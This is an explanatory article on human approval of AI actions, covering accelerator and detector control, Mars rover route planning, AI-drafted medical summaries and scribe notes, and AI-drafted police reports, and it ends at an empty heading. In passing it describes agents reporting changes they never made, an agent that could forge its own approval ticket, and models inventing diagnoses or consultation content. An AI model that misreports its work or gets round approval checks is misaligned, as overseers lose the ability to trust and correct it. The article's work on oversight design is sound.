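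In a single request, a user asked the system to find the largest and smallest gaps each device had used in the past three days, then move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the beam's height. The request specified 30 points across the range, a wait of 5 seconds after each move, and five measurements at a rate of five per second.

The system found the right channels and wrote three scripts. One calculated the range of gaps, another ran the scan and the last plotted the results. The plots showed no significant hysteresis, meaning the beam's size at a given gap did not depend on which way the magnets had been moving. The measurements took about an hour. Preparing them took a few minutes, compared with several hours for an expert writing the scripts by hand.

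The laboratory had configured the system to require an operator's approval for all write access. A scan moves each device about 60 times, so approving the script covers far more than one setting. An operator who approved only the initial plan would not have seen the range of gaps, because the first script had not yet calculated it. *Human Approval*, a guide to an earlier version of Osprey, describes a safer sequence in which the user approves the plan and later the code. The second approval helps only if the code displays the actual range and the operator reads it.

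The laboratory chose the strict policy, and other users of Osprey can choose differently. The guide lists a mode that requires approval for every operation and another, intended only for development, that requires none. It also gives sample code that reduces the approval requirements for operators during the day. The code checks who is asking and when, but not the machine's condition.

OSPREY's *Architecture Overview* describes a newer version, in which each direct write must pass a kill switch, a limits check and an approval step. A facility can set the approval step to "always", "skip" or "selective". Under "selective", Claude, the model that proposes the commands, also decides whether a person needs to approve them. One misjudgement by the model could then produce a bad command and let it bypass the operator's approval, leaving only the kill switch and the limits check to stop it.

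In the documentation's example, an operator requests 0.5 A more current in a magnet. The software reads the present value, 1.2 A, and prompts the operator to confirm writing 1.7 A to a named channel. The prompt correctly gives the exact target and value, but it omits the 1.2 A, and the sequence includes no second reading before the write. If someone else had raised the current to 1.6 A in the meantime, the operator would get an increase of only 0.1 A. The software does check the limits again as it writes, and afterwards it confirms that the magnet is at 1.7 A.

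### Quick Commands for a detector at CERN

The Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) signals when particles have collided in ALICE, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory. ALICE cannot record physics data without it, so operators often have to diagnose faults under time pressure. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant based on a language model that would help them.

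In the pilot, the assistant would only read data and documents, and could not carry out any control action. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The ratings would give some evidence of the assistant's accuracy before anyone let it propose commands, although an operator may not know at the time whether a suggestion was right.

The next stage would add a small set of "Quick Commands" to the operators' existing control panel. Each would be a pre-approved procedure with bounded parameters, such as resetting certain electronic boards under known safe conditions. The assistant could propose a command, along with a justification and a preview of the low-level operations. Only an operator with the right role could confirm it, and the assistant could never start a write by itself.

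The service that carries out the command would also check the command's preconditions against the detector's current state. If it found an unexpected beam condition or a conflicting alarm, it would block the command and show the operator the reason. This check should run after the operator confirms, since the beam may change while the operator is reading the preview.

Under this design, experts approve the procedure and its limits in advance, when they have time to test them, and an operator later decides whether to use it. Its main weakness is that the experts must foresee the dangerous conditions, because the service can block only those on its list. The design is still a proposal, so no results show how often its checks would stop a bad command.

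### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led the work and described it in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 metres on the second.

People normally plan these routes by setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

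JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. It also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. This was review in the strict sense, because the drivers had independent evidence and the authority to change the plan. These details come from Anthropic, which has an interest in describing the changes as minor. In its account, JPL says that Claude created the route without input from human planners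 and does not mention the later changes.

Nobody could have approved each movement as the rover made it, because a signal took about twenty minutes to reach Mars. The engineers had to approve the whole plan, and the rover's navigation system, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between waypoints. A twenty-minute delay is less of a problem on Mars than in the reactor, since boulders and sand ripples hardly move in that time. Mistakes can still have serious consequences. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

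Two successful drives are too few to show how often such plans contain serious errors. But if the engineers are right that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route, the drives show that engineers can review its plans and still save a useful amount of work.

### One action, a plan or a class of actions

The table applies the three kinds of approval to the reactor.

| What a person approves | Example | Main weakness | What software must check before each write |
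|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Raise pump A from 8 to 8.8 kW and pump B from 24 to 26.4 kW before 14:02 | Many prompts, with little view of the combined effect | Starting values, temperature, alarms and expiry |
| A plan | Raise the feed by 2 per cent three times, ten minutes apart | Later steps depend on conditions that nobody has seen yet | The same, and whether the previous step had the expected effect |
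| A class of actions | Lower the feed by up to 2 per cent whenever the program asks | No person considers the particular case | Preconditions, limits and total change per hour |

Approving actions one at a time gives the operator the most exact information, but it suits only infrequent commands. The undulator scan would have required answering a prompt about every 6 seconds for an hour. Nobody could have checked each one properly, and people who face constant prompts tend to approve them out of habit.

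Plan approval works better for a sequence like that, because the operator can see the purpose and the whole range of values. The approval should also specify when the sequence must stop. For the reactor, the sequence could stop if the temperature rises by more than 1 °C after any step, even if it is still far below the limit.

Sometimes the operator agrees with a command's aim but not its settings. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both simple confirmation and "return of control", which lets a person change the parameters or add information before execution. If the reactor's operator reduced the increase to 5 per cent, the new settings would be 8.4 and 25.2 kW. The server should treat the edited version as a new command and run every check again, since people also make mistakes when they edit.

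Approving a class of actions removes the prompt altogether. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) suggest always blocking listed dangerous actions, automatically allowing low-risk ones and sending everything else to a person. They sort actions by reversibility and potential damage. Overly coarse categories cause the system to block safe actions, and overly fine ones make the rules hard to maintain.

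A person can also delegate most of the work and keep control of the few steps with lasting effects. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who let AI agents write code and do much of the technical review, but decided herself what went into the live system and the agents' lasting project notes. She didn't have to follow every coding decision, but she did have to know what each automated reviewer had examined and what conclusions its findings could support. This arrangement focuses human attention on the steps where a mistake would be hardest to undo, though a single case can't show how well it works elsewhere.

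### Plans, authorisations and execution records

A plan describes what an agent intends to do. An authorisation record shows who allowed which action and under what conditions, and an execution record shows what the control system did. An agent may have its own version of all three in its conversation or memory. Du and colleagues warn that the agent's plan, remembered approval or statement of completion must not replace the corresponding record.

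An agent that relies on its memory of an approval can easily lose the conditions attached to it. It might summarise the operator's decision as "feed increase approved", dropping the pumps, the values and the expiry time, and apply it to the next batch. Even if the agent remembers every condition, the approval may no longer be valid, because the operator may have withdrawn it or the server may have already used it.

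The server should therefore look up the approval in a record that the agent cannot change. For software releases, the gate in Anthropic's guide finds the relevant change ticket and allows the release only if someone has approved that exact version. The guide warns that this works only if the agent cannot edit the tickets. Otherwise, the agent could create the approval it needs.

An agent can report a change it never made, as the agents in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant did, or miss a change that did happen. Suppose the server raises pump B to 26.4 kW, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the agent assumes the command failed and requests another 10 per cent, pump B will go to 29 kW.

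Du and colleagues advise checking with the service that executes commands before sending anything again. Wu and colleagues' database agent similarly never repeats a query automatically. Giving each command a unique identifier also lets the server recognise a repeat. Even so, an operation that involves several systems may be only partly complete. If pump A changes and pump B does not, the feeds are no longer in the ratio 1:3, and sending the whole command again may not correct it. The outcome of a request to cancel is also uncertain until the service confirms that it stopped the operation.

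Even an accurate execution record shows only that the command went through. A reading of 26.4 kW confirms pump B's power, but a blocked pipe could still prevent the extra flow. The plant should therefore keep separate entries for the request at 14:00:50, the operator's approval at 14:01:45, the controller's write at 14:01:50 and the flow meter's reading half a minute later. If the agent then reports that the feed has risen, the operator can check the report against the flow meter's entry.

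## Keeping AI drafts out of the medical record until they are signed

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a false diabetes diagnosis had entered his medical record in a summary written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health.

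The summary appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably caused by heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes with medicines and doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

### From a hospital letter to an invitation

The error probably took this route:

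1. The hospital sent a document about the patient to his general practice.
2. Annie drafted a summary and may have suggested clinical codes, the standard labels for diagnoses that other software can read.
3. A medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the record, noticed the mistake and began to correct the draft.
4. The summariser was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.
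5. A national system found the diabetes entry and sent the patient's details to the local screening service.
6. The service invited him to a screening.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS). Step 5 is an inference, since Nolan says only that the invitation was presumably based on the false summary, but such invitations normally arise this way. The government guidance *Diabetic eye screening cohort management* requires local services to use a system called GP2DRS as their main source of patients, which finds people by the diabetes code in their practice record. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* explains that the system removes manual processing and is "entirely reliant" on correct practice records.

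The summariser was therefore probably the last person who had to check the diagnosis before the invitation went out. A nurse questioned it the next day, but only because the patient happened to have a blood test booked.

Noble called the incident a one-off human error in a practice that made limited, supervised use of AI. He said Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

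The case for blaming the design is stronger than Noble's account suggests. The summariser had already found the error, so more careful reading would not have kept it out of the record. The software let the summariser file the uncorrected draft after starting to correct it. It also accepted a hospital in "Health City", which checking against a list of real hospitals would have caught. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the origin of the false text remains unknown, although the address looks like placeholder text. It is also hard to judge whether the incident was a one-off without a count of how often staff save uncorrected drafts.

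### Five barriers before the record

The first barrier is a separate draft store. The AI tool can write to this store but not to the medical record, and text moves from the store to the record only when someone signs it. Someone could still sign the wrong version, so once a person edits a draft, the software should keep the original for the audit trail but no longer let anyone sign it.

The second barrier is a status field that other systems act on. Many health systems exchange data using FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7. In release 4 of FHIR, HL7's *CompositionStatus* defines a "preliminary" document as one whose content may be incomplete or unverified, which would include an unsigned AI draft. A "final" document is complete, and an appropriate person has verified it.

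Release 5 uses "preliminary" differently. In HL7's *Resource Composition*, it means that verified early results are available, and a document with unverified data is "partial". If a hospital using release 4 sends an unchecked draft as "preliminary", a clinic using release 5 could take the draft as verified. Engineers who connect the two systems need to translate the status instead of copying it.

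DICOM, the standard for medical images and the reports that accompany them, avoids this ambiguity by using separate fields. DICOM (2026) requires every structured report to be marked "UNVERIFIED" or "VERIFIED". An optional second field shows whether the report is preliminary or final, so a report can be both verified and preliminary.

Like the status codes on sensor readings, these fields work only if the receiving program reads them. HL7's *Conformance Rules* classify status as information that a program cannot safely ignore, because it can reverse the meaning of a record. A program that uses the data must either interpret the status or reject the record. However, systems that only forward whole records unchanged do not have to check the status, so a draft can pass through several compliant systems before it reaches one that must.

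The third barrier is a label for AI-written content. HL7 has a code for this, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). HL7's draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, would require the code on every record that AI has produced or changed, even if it changed only one element. Software could also mark the elements that came from AI.

An earlier version of HL7's guide left the label optional because it might have adverse effects in some uses. In one example from that version, which is close to the Annie case, an AI tool reads a PDF laboratory report and turns it into coded records. The report is for HbA1c, a test doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Making the label mandatory is better for such records, because a later reader would otherwise have no reason to suspect that a model had entered the result. The guide is still changing, and HL7 says the current build is not an authorised publication.

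The AIAST label shows where the text came from, but not whether anyone has reviewed it. The label stays on the record after a clinician signs, so a program that blocked everything carrying it would also block properly checked notes. HL7 allows a separate provenance record to name the person who verified the output, but does not require one. Receiving systems therefore also need the record's status to determine whether they may use the text.

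A named signature is the fourth barrier. DICOM allows a report to be marked "VERIFIED" only if it is complete and records the name of an authorised person who accepts responsibility for the content, that person's organisation, and the date and time. HL7's FHIR standard has a field for whoever attests that a document is accurate, but the field is optional, so a document can be final without a named attester. FHIR lets a device be a document's author but not its attester. An organisation can also attest, so a practice that wants a person's signature must add that rule itself.

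The last barrier blocks coding, letters and automatic invitations until someone signs the draft. It matters most for preventing a case like Annie's, because GP2DRS checks for a code, not the summary text. If the software files the suggested codes immediately and holds back only the text, the patient can still receive an invitation. Suggested codes should therefore stay in the draft store, and the person signing should see them next to the text.

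Blocking unsigned drafts also delays correct information. If a patient has just developed diabetes and the note stays unsigned for a month, the screening service won't be notified for a month. Unsigned drafts therefore need a deadline and a named person who receives a reminder. Staff should pass on urgent findings directly rather than wait for the note to be signed.

### A record before and after signing

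In this invented example, a hospital writes to a practice about a patient with tonsillitis, and an AI tool wrongly adds diabetes to its summary of the letter. Dr Lee compares the draft summary with the letter, deletes the mention of diabetes and signs the summary. The statuses follow FHIR release 4.

| Part of the record | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Tonsillitis. Type 2 diabetes." | "Tonsillitis." |
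| Document status | Preliminary | Final |
| Diagnosis codes | Tonsillitis and type 2 diabetes, both unconfirmed and held in the draft store | Tonsillitis, confirmed |
| AI label | Present | Present |
| Signed by | Nobody | Dr Lee, 3 March, 14:20 |
| Letters, invitations and data extracts | Blocked | Allowed |

Now suppose the practice has no separate draft store and relies only on the status field. At 09:00 on 3 March, a screening program copies the patient's diagnoses, ignores the status, and adds the patient to its diabetes list more than five hours before Dr Lee signs. The practice's own record is correct from 14:20, but the screening program still has the false diagnosis, and someone will have to find and correct that copy.

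A program can make the same mistake even if it checks the document's status. In FHIR, a document points to separate entries that hold the supporting data, and HL7 designed these entries so other software can extract and reuse them. If the diabetes entry has no status of its own, nothing marks it as unconfirmed once a program extracts it from the preliminary document.

Research databases face a similar risk. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting records into a common research format, warns that a program may import "clinically inverted" records if it skips fields that change a record's meaning. A researcher counting people with diabetes would then include some patients whose records rule it out.

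### Errors in notes from AI scribes

Annie summarises documents, but many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived in 31.3 per cent of notes. The rate was 21 per cent for one product and just over 40 per cent for each of the others, but the products received the consultations in different ways, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking them.

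Many of the errors could affect treatment. One note listed a patient's paracetamol dose as half the correct amount. Another listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. When one clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, two products recorded the splint as fitted.

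The scribes had no access to patient records, which made some errors more likely than in a clinic. Without the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented, the rate falls to 24.8 per cent.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0 per cent of suspected errors, up from 9.3 per cent. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But they also judged that all 13 suspected errors in their samples that the panel had rejected were genuine. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever an auditor flags.

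Other published rates are hard to compare because the studies used different methods. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47 per cent of them. This is a rate per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of one note in three. If errors fell independently, a note of 20 such sentences would have about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

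Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to find. A clinician can notice a wrong drug by reading the draft, but has to remember the consultation to notice a missing one. Omissions made up 23 per cent of errors in the study by Fox and colleagues, and between 54 and 86 per cent in the four earlier studies they compared it with.

Clinicians make mistakes in their notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by an AI scribe's own vendor (Palm and colleagues, 2025) that found invented content in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The relevant comparison for a hospital is between signed AI notes and the notes its clinicians would otherwise have written. These error rates don't provide that comparison because they describe drafts, and clinicians may correct some errors before signing.

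The studies also do not establish how much clinicians edit the drafts. A hospital with a separate draft store can find out by comparing each draft with the signed version. It should also check a sample of notes against recordings, because a low rate of editing can mean either accurate drafts or cursory review. Cursory review is a realistic possibility, since doctors in one experiment sent patients flawed replies drafted by AI.

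### Errors that patients found

In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), the patient watchdog Healthwatch England reported several cases in which patients noticed errors that health professionals had missed. One patient, who was also a health professional, found a false diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo. The watchdog collected only 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so they do not show how common such errors are. It said it was unclear whether AI scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

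The watchdog's warning reached the national press in August. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, one patient read in an AI-written note that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". Other notes replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, omitted an instruction to get more migraine medicine, and falsely recorded that the doctor had advised continuing to take Prozac.

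The demyelination note would have read naturally without "null", so a doctor checking only for fluency would have had no reason to question it. Comparing the note with the test result would have exposed the error immediately.

An AI scribe can also invent parts of a consultation that it did not record. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* describes a case in which the recording stopped halfway through and the software made up the rest. An automatic check could catch this by comparing the length of the recording with the length of the appointment and holding the draft if they differ widely.

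The Next Web favours letting patients check their notes. This would help because patients know what they said and which medicines they take. But many will not know whether a test result was recorded correctly, and some will not read the note. Patients also usually see a note after it has entered the record, when other systems may already have copied it.

### What the time savings have to pay for

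*The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) summarises an NHS evaluation of scribes in more than 17,000 patient encounters. Appointments were 8.2 per cent shorter, clinicians spent 23.5 per cent more time interacting directly with patients, and scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, 2026) describes a British survey in which general practitioners reported clear gains in efficiency but had concerns about accuracy in complex and multilingual consultations.

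If an AI scribe saves a doctor two to three minutes per consultation, it saves 60 to 90 minutes over a day of 30 consultations. Checking each note for one extra minute would take 30 of those minutes. At the error rate that Fox and colleagues found, about nine of the 30 drafts would contain at least one error, so the extra minute is probably worthwhile. The doctor would still finish earlier than without the scribe. But if the clinic used all the saved time to book more patients, the doctor would have no time for the extra checking.

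Hassey and Gooch accept the figures but argue that AI scribes may remove moments in which doctors think about the case. If they are right, losing those moments would also weaken review. A doctor who starts from the model's finished note does not have to work out what the patient's symptoms indicate, and so may miss a gap they could have noticed while writing the note themselves.

### Who must approve a note, and when

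NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) states that users must check notes and letters before adding any information to a patient's record, and that they remain responsible for its accuracy. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users approve any output "prior to further actions". Together these rules cover the note and everything that follows from it, including codes, letters and referrals.

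The rules let each organisation decide how users check drafts, including what evidence they compare with the draft and how soon after the consultation they do so. The guidance recommends regular audits of clinical notes and lists automation bias among the risks. Healthwatch England has asked regulators to set consistent standards for how staff check summaries. In its polling of 4,039 adults, 69 per cent said a clear commitment to check the content would make them more comfortable with scribes.

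Whether the software enforces the rule depends on the product. NHS England suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether users can review the clinical codes a scribe generates and control what it writes into other systems. A supplier can answer "no" to either question and still sell the product. NHS England's registry of suppliers gives limited reassurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete.

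The guidance also calls for scribes to connect directly to the patient record. This avoids copy-and-paste errors, such as putting a note in the wrong patient's file, but it also lets the scribe write to the record. The direct connection should therefore lead to the draft store, and notes should enter the record only after they are signed.

Medical device law covers only some of these tools. The Next Web reports that the MHRA, the British regulator, said in August 2026 that software that only transcribes speech is not a medical device, while software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be one. Annie was registered in the lowest-risk class of device. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of tools in this class before it enters a record, whereas Noble referred only to a "human reviewer". A practice should decide whether the reviewer must be a clinician before it gives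 anyone the right to sign.

The person signing also needs evidence to check the draft against. For a summary of a hospital letter, that is the letter itself, which the software can display beside the draft. For a consultation, it is the clinician's memory and, if the practice keeps one, the recording. Clinicians may forget details or confuse one consultation with another, so a sensible local rule would require them to sign on the same day. If they sign later, the software could require them to check the draft against the recording or transcript first.

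## Preserving the AI draft behind a police report

Many police departments could not compare AI drafts with the reports officers signed, because the software that wrote the drafts did not keep them. An officer's signature shows who accepted the report, but not which sentences the software wrote and which the officer added or corrected. If a statement in the report turns out to be false, a court may need to know where it came from.

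### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-studied product is Draft One, which the American body-camera manufacturer Axon introduced in 2024. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The system uploads the audio and transcribes it, and a draft can be ready to generate about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether anyone was arrested.
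3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model writes a narrative, with a standard length of 300 to 500 words.
5. The officer edits the narrative and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it.
6. The officer submits the report to a supervisor or pastes the text into the department's own records system.

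The model uses words but not images, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while recording. The software has several safeguards, but departments can switch off or relax most of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | The draft marks missing facts with "[INSERT]", and the officer cannot submit it until the marks are gone | The officer can delete a blank without filling it |
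| Sign-off | The officer confirms having reviewed the draft | The department can change the wording |
| Blocked incidents | By default, no drafts for felonies or arrests | The department can allow both |
| Inserted errors | The software adds absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of squirrels, for the officer to remove | Optional |
| Minimum change | The officer must change 10 to 40 per cent of the words | Optional, and the department can reduce it to a warning |
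| AI notice | A header or footer can disclose the use of AI | Optional, and the officer can delete it |

The minimum-change rule is a poor measure of whether an officer has checked the draft, because moving words around counts as changing them. In a 400-word draft, an officer could reach 10 per cent by rearranging 40 words. A department can also give someone access to Draft One without letting them play the recordings. That person would see only the transcript the model used, which may contain the same mistakes as the draft.

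### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's own manuals. It found that the software saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window, the draft disappeared. The audit log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained or what the officer changed.

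Some departments could not tell which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a notice at the bottom of every such report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

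EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but Axon confirmed its main finding. An Axon product manager said that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, and that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, a spokesperson gave another reason, that Draft One mirrored the usual police process, in which departments keep only the final, approved report.

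Saving every draft adds to the burden of disclosure, since lawyers may have to examine each one. But the comparison with ordinary drafts is weak. As EFF points out, an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas a Draft One report has two sources. An officer can explain in court why they wrote a sentence and later deleted it, but can't explain why a model wrote one.

Axon has since planned a retention feature to help agencies comply with new laws that require them to keep AI drafts. According to Axon's guide, the feature is scheduled for December 2025 and is off by default. It saves the version the officer sees before editing, but not the edits. The guide also describes a report that lists Draft One use across a department, which would help with requests like the one in Lafayette.

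Departments can keep the drafts indefinitely or, in some configurations, delete them automatically along with the recordings. Axon warns against automatic deletion if a department has to keep reports longer than recordings. In its Records product, redacting a narrative while partially sealing a case deletes the whole original draft, so a department that wants a copy has to download it first.

### What California and Utah require

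The California Legislature's *SB 524* dates the governor's signature to 10 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* sets four main duties for reports written fully or partly with AI:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently, on each page or in the body, that AI wrote some or all of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
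- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio it used.

The law also limits what vendors may do with police data. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can still point out an error in the draft but can't treat the draft as the officer's own earlier account. This addresses part of the concern about disclosure.

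An earlier version of the California bill would have required agencies to keep every draft, not just the first. A reader who compares the first draft with the final report can see what changed, but not who made each change or when, which matters if a supervisor sends a report back for correction.

The Utah Legislature acted first with *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. Any police report or other record made with such AI must contain a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read the document and reviewed it for accuracy. The law covers more kinds of document than California's, which targets software that drafts reports from camera recordings or dictation. But Utah does not require agencies to keep the AI draft, so readers learn that AI contributed to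 a report but can't find out what it contributed.

In 2026 the senator behind Utah's law proposed a further bill that would have made agencies publish which safeguard settings they required, left off or let staff bypass (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The Senate passed it with no votes against, but it failed in the House on 6 March (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026).

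The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative produced with AI assistance, according to EFF. In Michigan, Wayne County prosecutor Kym Worthy warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise court cases. She was still working on a policy in October 2026, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

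### The officer who turned into a frog

About seven months after Utah's certification rule took effect, a police report from Heber City became national news. A police sergeant told FOX 13 News, in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, that an AI-written report had claimed an officer turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing two products, Draft One and a cheaper rival called Code Four, and it is unclear from the sergeant's account which one produced the report.

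Even the origin of the story is uncertain. In the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's police chief tells a similar story about another department, West Jordan's, in which "Harry Potter" was on the television. He had told it to the city council in late October, before Heber City's trial of the software began. There may have been two incidents, or the story of one incident may have changed in the retelling. A saved draft linked to its recording would show which explanation is correct.

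Any officer who reads such a draft will delete the frog, but the same fault could also produce a believable sentence. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have attributed a character's threat to the suspect. In EFF's example, a person says "yeah" to show they are listening, and a model could record it as agreement or even a confession. To catch that error, the officer has to remember the conversation accurately or replay the recording.

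Wrong names and numbers are just as hard to notice, because a number plate with one wrong digit looks as convincing as the right one. Lafayette's officers also tested Form One, a separate Axon product that fills in parts of a report. It struggled with names and number plates even when people said them clearly on the recording, according to police emails obtained by Forbes and described in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

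An officer's memory is also an imperfect check. In Draft One's standard sign-off, the officer confirms that the report matches their recollection, but David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told the Park Record that reading an AI draft could alter that recollection. If he is right, an officer could sincerely certify an error that the draft introduced, though the recording would still show what people said.

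### Time saved and accuracy lost

Police departments buy these products mainly to save time, but the best evidence suggests that the early version of Draft One did not save any. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with Draft One or in the usual way, and timed each of 755 reports from opening to submission. In the main analysis, reports by officers assigned Draft One took about 30 minutes less on average, but a few extremely long reports made this estimate so imprecise that it was compatible with anything from a large decrease in time to a large increase.

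A further analysis, excluding the longest 5 per cent of reports, is more informative. Officers without AI took about 47 minutes per report, and those with AI took about 3 minutes longer. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost, which rules out anything close to the halving that Axon advertises. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect. One likely reason is that much of the work, such as entering the details of every witness and piece of property, is separate from the narrative.

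The trial covered one department and used a version of the software built on GPT-4. A better model's drafts might need fewer corrections, but officers would still have to check them and fill in the other fields.

Officers' impressions were more favourable than the timestamps. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Manchester officers afterwards in *Writing at the speed of hype*, and 48 per cent of those who had used Draft One reported saving time. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. The reports written with Draft One may have covered simpler incidents, since its default settings exclude felonies and arrests.

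Careful checking also uses up the time that AI drafting saves. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial partly for this reason. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, turned on the setting that inserts errors because it considered them necessary to make deputies read the drafts. The time savings then became less impressive, and the office did not buy the product. Heber City had left the setting off, and its police chief told the Park Record he had not known about it.

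The chief expected supervisors to catch faulty reports. In a 2026 experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 reviewers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 22 years. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, notes that 20 of the reports were AI-assisted. The reviewers did not know which, and when asked to guess, they did no better than a coin flip.

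The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (*p* = 0.038), equivalent to a fall from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. They found no overall difference in quality and approved both kinds of report at the same rate, about 22 per cent. The accuracy result is only suggestive, because it was one of six ratings and measured how accurate the reports seemed. The reviewers also couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, which matters more for an audit trail. King County's ban therefore depends on officers disclosing their use of AI, and a supervisor's approval can't replace a saved draft.

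Axon, the vendor of Draft One, reported better results in its own study (2024), which found that the tool improved terminology and coherence. But a more coherent report is not necessarily more accurate. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that a different tool, tested in Britain to turn interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements, produced hallucinations and was less readable than officers' own statements.

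### What the audit trail needs to hold

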